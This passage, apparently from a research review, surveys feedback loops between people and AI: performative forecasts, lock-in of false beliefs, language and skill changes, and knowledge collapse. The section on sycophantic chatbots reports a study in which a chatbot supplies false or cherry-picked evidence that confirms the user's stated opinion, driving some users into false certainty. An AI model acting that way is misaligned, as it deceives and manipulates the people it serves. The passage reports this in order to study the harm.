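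An attractive home can raise both the estimate and the price, so Fu and colleagues isolated the estimate's effect by using three updates to the algorithm in 2019 that suddenly changed the estimates of many homes. A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733% on average, so a 5% overestimate of a $400,000 home would add about $14,700. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by another 0.081% for a given asking price.

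In simulations by Fu and colleagues, however, errors soon faded, because each error caused a smaller one at the next step and the algorithm averages over many similar homes. The researchers then compared neighbourhoods where prices had been unusually high or low just after the United States declared the COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. The differences disappeared within a few months, although people who had already sold too cheaply still lost money. This fading fits the theory's prediction that a loop settles down when each response is weak enough.

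The estimates may still do more good than harm. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* describes a study in which the estimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36%, because sellers who were less uncertain about a home's value could hold out for better offers. Some sellers lost out when the estimate was too low, but the overall effect was positive.

Some predictions are meant to change the outcome they predict. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports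 that schools received no guidelines on how to act on the scores, which may be one reason the system had little or no effect.

Experiments can measure such effects more directly. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded their clicks. They used this data to estimate how far a search engine can steer its users just by changing the order of results. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose giving different groups different predictions and comparing what happens to them. They find that the effect is undetectable if the groups are too small. This could be a serious limitation in medicine, where giving patients deliberately altered predictions may be unethical.

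### Where the theory fits language models badly

In the basic theory, Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people respond to each model as if it were the first anyone had deployed, so the same model always produces the same data. This seems wrong for chatbots. In the experiments on diagnosing an invented disease, people kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off, so their response to the next model would depend on the last one. Some later versions of the theory include memory of earlier models, but then the data depend on the state of the population as well as the model.

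A chatbot also often has no outcome to predict, so preference learning relies on people's approval, which the chatbot may itself change. A stable chatbot would then satisfy the people it has helped to shape, but its answers could still be inaccurate.

The convergence theorem requires a loss with a single, sharply curved minimum. The loss of a large neural network has many minima, and nobody has measured how much people's writing or ratings change when the model's parameters do. So we can't use the theorem to predict whether retraining a chatbot will converge. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the framework to language models that help generate and select their own training data. Even there, the convergence results hold only under certain conditions, and the uncertainty in one round of training carries over into the next.

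Hardt avoids the problem of many minima by assuming that each round of training fits its data perfectly. If a share λ of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human writing by λ. With 10% fresh text, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round. But if developers keep all the old machine-generated text and add to it at the same rate, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

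These results are useful for thinking about model collapse, but they depend on a supply of human text that the model has not affected. If people start to write more like the model, the new human text changes too, and the model may converge to a way of writing that it helped to create.

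## How mutual trust can settle a false belief

People and AI systems that learn from each other can end up agreeing on something false. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical model of how this could happen and argue that this feedback loop can produce lock-in, a state in which a population holds a belief so firmly that new evidence no longer changes it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

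Suppose 100 people and one AI adviser are trying to estimate how many days a certain kind of headache usually lasts. In each round, everyone, including the adviser, sees one new case. The headaches vary in length, but on average the cases give the right answer.

Each person then tells the adviser how long they think the headaches last and how confident they are. The adviser combines these opinions and sends the same summary to everyone. Each person adds the summary to what they have seen for themselves and reports the result in the next round.

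People mistakenly treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinions. Someone who has seen ten cases gets those cases back, mixed with everyone else's, and counts them again. This makes the person more confident, and the adviser treats the added confidence as if it came from new cases. Otherwise everyone reasons well, using Bayes' theorem to give more weight to more confident opinions.

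The harm from assuming that an AI's evidence is independent of one's own depends on how much the evidence overlaps. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who makes this assumption loses nothing if it is true. In the lock-in model, it becomes less true with every round. The adviser in that model sees only people's overall opinions. If people instead reported only the cases they had seen, the adviser could count each case once, and the problem would not arise.

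### The threshold

In the model, confidence is the precision of a belief (one divided by its variance), and each new case adds one unit. The weight λ₁ is the share of each person's stated confidence that the adviser accepts, and λ₂ is the share of the adviser's confidence that each person accepts. A weight of 0.1 means treating a claim based on 100 cases as if it were based on ten. Qiu and colleagues call these weights trust, but the weights describe what people do with the adviser's output, which is closer to reliance.

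With N agents (the adviser and N − 1 people), each of whom has seen p cases, confidence changes as follows:

person's confidence next round = p + λ₂ × adviser's confidence

adviser's confidence next round = p + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each person's confidence

If every person becomes one unit more confident, the adviser gains (N − 1)λ₁ units in the next round, and each person gains (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in the round after that. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

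(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so each echo is weaker than the last and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so the echoes grow and a false belief sets in. The table shows the equations' results after 50 rounds, when the people and the adviser have seen a total of 5,050 cases.

| Both weights | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Each person's confidence, in cases | Share of a person's belief that comes directly from their own cases |
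|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 238 | 21% |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | about 149,000 | 0.03% |

In the second row, people are as confident as if they had seen about 30 times as many cases as the whole group has. More data do not help, because each person gains only one new case per round while the confidence from old cases grows by about 20%. The earliest cases have passed through the loop the most times, so they dominate the final belief. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 1.1, and all settled on a wrong value.

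Qiu and colleagues extend the result to people whose weights differ and whose trust changes slowly. The relevant quantity is then the sum, over all the people, of the adviser's weight on each person times that person's weight on the adviser. If 31 of the 100 people in the second row ignored the adviser, the sum would fall to 0.99, just below the threshold.

### How wrong the group would be

The proof shows that the error never disappears, but not that it is large. With weights of 0.12, the equations give a final belief about as accurate as the average of 650 cases, the number the group sees in its first seven rounds. If single cases typically differed from the true average by two days, the group would typically be wrong by only about two hours, though it would still be far too confident.

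A serious false belief therefore requires an additional cause, such as an early error that many people share. If everyone's first cases came from the same misleading source, averaging would not remove the error, and the loop would preserve it after better evidence arrived.

The threshold also depends heavily on how trust changes as the group grows. If the weights stayed fixed, weights of only about 0.00003 would pass it in a group of a billion users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large N does not guarantee lock-in. The adviser in the model adds up everyone's confidence, which would be right if the opinions were independent. If it instead gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), it would follow the average person's confidence, and the threshold would become λ₂ > 1. People would then have to believe the adviser more than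 its stated confidence justified.

The model is too optimistic about how easily people recover from a false belief. The people in it keep a separate, accurate record of the cases they have seen, so anyone who stopped listening to the adviser would immediately return to a sound belief. The experiments with the invented disease suggest that real people may not recover so easily.

### A simulation with language models

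Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the adviser and 100 people. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. They included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.

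In each round, the simulated people consulted the adviser, which could see the group's opinions, and then updated their own. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions became less varied, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

The instructions made convergence likely. They described the adviser as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. They also asked the adviser to choose one of the existing opinions rather than report a range of views. The topics were matters of opinion and the simulation introduced no new evidence, so the results cannot show that a group would hold on to a false belief against the evidence.

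Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people here. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some simulated listeners could see how many recommendations each song already had. Their choices departed from independent judgement about nine times as far as people's had in a similar experiment from 2006, or four times as far when the most popular songs were listed first. The comparison is rough because people in the earlier experiment downloaded songs rather than recommending them. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were listed first. GPT-4.1 nano was not among the 13 models, but this pattern suggests that a small model would herd more than people do.

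Other simulations with AI agents need the same caution. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a consensus among AI agents was far harder to remove than to establish, which resembles lock-in. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of language models agree too readily. In their final answers, 86% of the groups using a chat model and 96% of those using a reasoning model agreed completely.

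### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in among real users. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website giving access to OpenAI's models. If new versions of a model feed people's own ideas back to them, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, particularly after OpenAI replaces one version with the next.

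A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair from users' messages. The score is 0 for identical concepts and 1 for unrelated ones. The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

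Diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users. Among GPT-3.5 users, it rose on three of the six measures, including the main one, and fell on the other three.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched versions. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where several other measures showed no significant change and one pointed towards more diversity.

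A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences in language, length of conversation and other factors. Version switches were estimated to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The effect on the main measure fell just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new model version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so people may ask it different questions even if it has learned nothing from them. No comparison group used an unchanged model over the same period. The analysis also measured which subjects people raised, and two people who both write about abortion may disagree completely. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but are weak evidence that one caused the changes, and they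 do not show anyone adopting a false belief.

### People who discount the echo

The lock-in model assumes that people never suspect they are hearing their own opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if they do. Its model has only one user and one chatbot, and the loop runs within a single conversation.

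The simulated user is deciding between two answers and starts with no preference. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply is a true fact chosen at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if that evidence is false. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

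Users almost never became certain of a false belief when the chatbot was impartial. When it was always sycophantic, half of the users who trusted it did, because the first opinion they happened to state determined what they ended up believing. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, since the chatbot could still choose facts that supported the user's opinion.

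Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better than those who didn't. They did best when it was sycophantic most of the time, because they noticed and stopped learning from it. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still became certain of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. They also did worse with a chatbot that chose which true facts to share than with one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

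The simulation suggests that knowing about the echo weakens a loop but may not break it. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, who can ask a friend or close the app. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Torres eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

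### People who hear other people

Real users also learn from friends, newspapers and colleagues. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections in a model where each person repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they know with the output of an AI system. That output is itself a weighted average of the population's past and current opinions. People in the model always reach a consensus, and the paper examines how far it is from the average of what they originally observed.

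Talking to other people can cause errors even without AI. Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The larger group should have 67% of the influence on the final opinion, but it has 76% under the equations. An AI makes this error worse if the two groups rely on it equally and more than 80% of its training weight is on the larger group. Giving the smaller group extra weight can help, but it can also overcorrect.

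The threshold in this model is for how quickly the AI updates. If it updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve the consensus across the range of social networks and patterns of AI use that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, but almost none do if it follows current opinion too closely. Having separate AI systems for different topics, each learning from the people who know about its topic, always improves the consensus compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic.

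Acemoglu and colleagues' results therefore support the concern about fast feedback through a single adviser, but not the claim that enough trust guarantees a confident false belief. The people in their model average opinions without adding up confidence, so nobody becomes more certain. They also receive no new evidence after the start, so we cannot tell from the model whether better evidence would change their minds.

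Having several AI advisers may help less than it seems to. When Spiro compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The models are now old, and newer ones may differ more from one another.

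### What works against lock-in

Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from people could pull a population away from lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

Their equations suggest that a fact-check would do little if people treated it as one more observation. Above the threshold, the group's exaggerated confidence would soon overwhelm it. But a fact-check can also show people that the adviser was wrong, which can lead them to trust it less. This reduces λ₂, and if enough people respond this way, the product falls below 1. Experts may help in a similar way. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models users who talk to chatbots, to each other and to "teachers". If the teachers start out wrong too, a few who quickly realise their mistake do more good than a larger number who are slower.

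Training on tasks with checkable answers can lower the other weight, λ₁. When a program tests a model's code or checks its mathematical proof, the reward does not depend on what anyone believes. If a model learned about a subject only this way, λ₁ would be zero for that subject and the loop could not form, however much people trusted the model. This is a strong protection in programming and mathematics, but it is much harder to apply to advice about headaches, and most moral and political questions have no such test.

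A model that reasons at length can also entrench its own starting opinion. When someone weighs evidence rationally, their starting opinion alone should not predict which way their opinion will change. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested several families of language models and found that their starting opinions often did predict the change. In forecasting, where the answers later became known, models that entrenched their opinions more tended to be less accurate.

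Developers could also teach models to recognise repeated evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on reports marked as either new observations or repeats of old ones. With ordinary training, eight repetitions of the same evidence shifted one model's belief by an average amount that would move a probability from 50% to 73%. With the new training, the shift would move it only to 52%. The models still responded to new evidence.

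Huang and colleagues also found large improvements in a simulated feedback loop, though no people took part. Their method relies on someone labelling the source of every report. But a person who writes on a forum that four-day headaches are usually nothing to worry about rarely adds that the idea came from a chatbot, and may not remember where it came from.

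## Effects on language, skills and shared knowledge

If people adapt to AI systems outside the laboratory, the change should appear in what large groups write, say, choose and know how to do. Researchers have found such changes in several areas. They have much less evidence that these changes affect later models, which would close the feedback loop.

### Words that models favour

Chatbots overuse certain words, so their influence on language is fairly easy to trace. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 of these words in 1.2 million biomedical papers. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often it would have appeared without chatbots. "These", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. Combining many of the words, they estimated that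 89% of that month's papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share in astronomy at 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

Much of this is probably help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the 2025 share at 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for other countries. Papers from the second group once contained far fewer of the marker words, but by 2025 both groups used them about equally often.

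Word counts can't show whether authors' own habits have changed, because a chatbot may have written the words. Authors also remove words associated with chatbots. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in preprint abstracts from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT, while the less conspicuous "significant" continued to become more common.

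Heavy use of AI has not obviously made scientific writing poorer. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. Usage trends changed after 2022 for about 1,070 of the 14,484 common words tested, but most trends in vocabulary, structure and choice of topic continued as before. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike faster after 2022, but much of this change disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences and authors' roles. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) reports that vocabulary grew faster after 2023 than earlier trends predicted.

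### The same words in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of changed habits, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that appeared to be spontaneous conversation. They compared each word with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

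In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Sports podcasts showed no rise. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its control in the science and technology podcasts, perhaps because people had come to associate it with AI, but "boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

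Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT and found no comparable rise in the use of these words. This is evidence against the main rival explanation, that the words were already becoming more common and ChatGPT only reflected the trend.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but one chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people.

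A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker effect. It compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in all. Twenty words associated with AI became roughly 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms barely changed. But only five of the 20 rose significantly, and two fell significantly. One of the five was "align", which people may say more often because they now talk about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the cause.

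Like Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, Yakura and colleagues argue that developers can no longer treat human language as independent of AI. Yakura's team did not train a model on the changed speech to test whether it affects AI in turn. GPT-5 uses "delve" much less than earlier models did, so any increase in people's use of the word did not make that model use it more.

### Better work that is more alike

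AI can improve each person's work while making a group's work more uniform. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, readers judged AI-assisted stories more creative than unassisted ones, but the assisted stories resembled each other more, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found small gains in creative performance and less diverse ideas. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), diversity fell further as more people adopted the same AI agent, and using more varied agents helped preserve it.

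Participants in such experiments often have little reason to be original. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) therefore offered some participants bonuses for originality and others bonuses for technical quality. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot.

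Most participants who had a chatbot asked it for a complete draft. The drafts were very similar, with many stories opening "I woke up...", but people edited them heavily and restored much of the variety. Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more diverse and had a similar but statistically insignificant effect on the stories. Even so, AI-assisted work remained more uniform than unassisted work on most measures. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, so practice with the tools may not reduce this uniformity.

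Some experiments have found that AI can make people's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before asking for their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, but no more creative. This may be because participants received the AI's ideas as examples to react to rather than as a draft to edit.

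Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had 879 people and a number of AI agents repeatedly choose, rewrite and pass on stories. AI-only networks started out with more diverse stories than mixed networks, but the mixed networks later overtook them. Measuring only the first round would have led to the wrong conclusion that AI-only networks keep more variety.

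These networks passed stories from one writer to the next, but the AI model did not learn from them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models favour common phrasings, users absorb them, and writing grows more uniform with each cycle. The studies it reviews support parts of this account, including a loss of stylistic variety on Reddit, but the paper assumes that the more uniform writing feeds back into new models.

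### What people choose from recommendations

A recommender system can widen each person's choices while narrowing the population's choices overall. If a shop persuades every customer to try the same three new products, each customer buys a wider range, but sales become more concentrated.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. They tested eight recommendation algorithms, retrained them every month for two simulated years, and varied the share of choices that came from recommendations.

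As the share of choices that came from recommendations rose, individuals spread their choices slightly more evenly on Amazon and clearly more evenly on Last.fm. Across all users, however, Amazon sales generally became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when every choice came from a recommendation. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little.

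Individuals' choices also narrowed as each simulation went on. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop erodes individual variety, but the same trend appeared at every level of use they tested, even when nobody followed a recommendation. When people chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were their own past favourites, which may have caused much of the narrowing.

Field experiments have found opposite effects. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested recommendations based on similar customers' purchases at a large online retailer. Individuals explored more products, but total sales became more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues (2020) found the reverse on Spotify, where personalised podcast recommendations reduced the variety of what each listener played by about 12% but increased the variety across all listeners by about 6%. Recommendations based on popularity may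 lead people to the same items, while those based on each person's existing tastes may lead them to different ones.

The return path from users to the AI system is clearest for recommenders, because platforms routinely retrain them on users' latest choices. How much this retraining adds is still uncertain, because the two field experiments compared people who received different recommendations and did not isolate the effect of retraining on later choices.

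### Skill when the AI is switched off

In medicine, the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI system can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

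The doctors were experienced, so it would be serious if their detection rate fell by about a fifth within months. However, the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The centres also became busier, with total examinations, including those with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths even if they had not come to depend on the system.

Randomised trials of learning give stronger evidence of cause, though over shorter periods. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Those with the tutoring version, which gave hints prepared with teachers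 instead of answers, scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam.

Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster at the task. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

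AI can also help people learn more. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with physics classes for 194 Harvard students. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They were tested straight after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

A widely reported 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, many of whom could not quote from their own essays afterwards. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider the study weak evidence of lasting harm because it was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking.

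None of these studies examined whether the change in skill affected new AI models. It could, because doctors help produce the labels that train medical AI. If nobody notices a growth in the bowel, it stays in the patient and no pathologist examines it, so the recording may enter a training set labelled as normal. This effect is plausible, but researchers have not yet shown that it matters.

### Go players after AlphaGo

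Professional players of the board game Go made markedly better decisions after AlphaGo, a program made by the company DeepMind, began to beat top professionals. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) documents this improvement in 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong program to estimate how good each move was. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these novel moves became associated with better play.

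Some of the improvement may come from players memorising the programs' openings, which a program would rate highly. This would still be real improvement, since the programs play better than any human. But the possibility makes the result weaker evidence that players now think better for themselves.

Novelty can also increase while variety falls, as would happen in chess if every professional adopted the same surprising opening. Riedl and Bogert found something like this in a 2024 study of 52,000 players, described in *AI and jobs* (2025). Feedback from AI improved individuals' play, but players converged on similar openings.

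Go is a favourable case for learning from AI. Every game ends with a clear result, and professionals have to play tournaments without help, so they have a strong reason to understand what they learn from a program. Human play also has little influence on the programs in return. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up bad habits from human players.

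### Questions that people no longer ask in public

In most fields, models can't learn from themselves as reliably as they can in Go, so developers depend on what people publish. One important source is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These included Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was then of little help. The fall was not limited to beginners or poor questions.

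The comparison sites make a general decline in online forums an unlikely explanation. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning just as much as before, only in private chats and company wikis that researchers can't see. In that case the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

There is less evidence about Wikipedia. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The fall in writing matters more for future training data, since fewer readers need not mean less knowledge.

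A public answer on Stack Overflow is useful training data because the person who asked can report whether it worked, and other programmers can correct it. If the person asks a chatbot instead, the chatbot's developer may get a record of the question, but the answer comes from its own model, and developers of other models get nothing. There is good evidence that public data is being lost, but harm to later models is still an assumption. Language models have still become far better at programming since 2022, helped by training on code that is checked automatically. Models may depend more on public answers in subjects without such checks.

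### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how useful AI advice could eventually leave everyone worse off. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. General knowledge is the same for everyone, and context-specific knowledge is useless without it.

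When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge about their own problem and add to the knowledge that others share. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. But the doctor gets almost none of the benefit of that addition, so the model assumes that people consider only the case in front of them when they decide how much effort to make.

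AI then offers accurate advice about each case. This makes effort less worthwhile, so people learn less and add less to the common stock. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. With X for the precision of general knowledge, E for people's average effort, λ for how much that effort adds and Σ² for how fast the world changes, the stock in the next round is

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λE))

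As X falls, advice about particular cases becomes harder to use, which further reduces the reward for learning.

An invented example shows how a gain can turn into a loss. It sets Σ² to 0.1, λ to 20 and the model's other constants to 1, and assumes that effort changes by 2% for every 1% change in its reward. Without AI, people get both parts of a decision right 61% of the time. When they get an AI whose information about each case is twice as precise as what they know before making any effort, success jumps to 81%, but effort falls by about 95%. By the eighth round, success is below its original level, and it eventually settles at 38%.

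General knowledge, X, shrinks in this example but does not vanish. Whether it vanishes depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X falls to a quarter of its value, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. With ε at 2, the effort people make falls only to a quarter, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With ε at 6, it falls to 1/64, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

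The dividing line is an elasticity of 4. Above that, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can still keep it, but the amount it needs to start with grows as AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses no matter how much the society starts with.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity of learning effort, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap. An elasticity above 4 would mean that a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%. That seems high for professions with compulsory training and exams, but it might be realistic for casual learning. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could increase general knowledge.

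The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues cite its contribution to protein design. In an extension where AI does produce new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still shrink. In the basic model, the accuracy of the AI's advice stays fixed however little people know, so the harm comes entirely from people's inability to use good advice.

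Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the drastic policy that follows from the model, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. This would deny people correct medical or financial advice now to prevent a harm whose size depends on a number nobody has measured. The model also supports the much safer policy of improving how people pool what they learn, such as through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely.

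## Why mutual adaptation is hard to measure

The model of collapsing knowledge depends on how much people change their effort to learn when the reward for learning changes, which nobody has measured. There are also few good estimates of how much AI use outside short experiments changes what people believe, write and approve of, or of how much of that change reaches later models. To make these estimates, researchers need to know what people would have done without AI, which gets harder to find out as more people use it.

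### Accurate forecasts can conceal influence

A developer might look for influence by checking a model's forecasts against what happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows why this can fail.

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the pupils with a forecast of 70% go on to graduate. (This describes the forecast, whereas calibrated trust describes the person using it.) An auditor can also check the match within groups. With x for a pupil's recorded features, p for the announced probability and y for the outcome (1 for graduating, 0 for dropping out), a forecast passes a test c if

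average of c(x, p) × (y − p) ≈ 0

If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, the test checks whether the forecasts for girls were too high or too low on average.

Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that pass any finite list of such tests, as long as each test varies continuously with p. The result holds however people respond to the forecasts. It covers abrupt responses, such as drivers all avoiding a road once an app predicts a jam, because the forecaster may choose at random between several forecasts. Four times as much data roughly halves the error bound.

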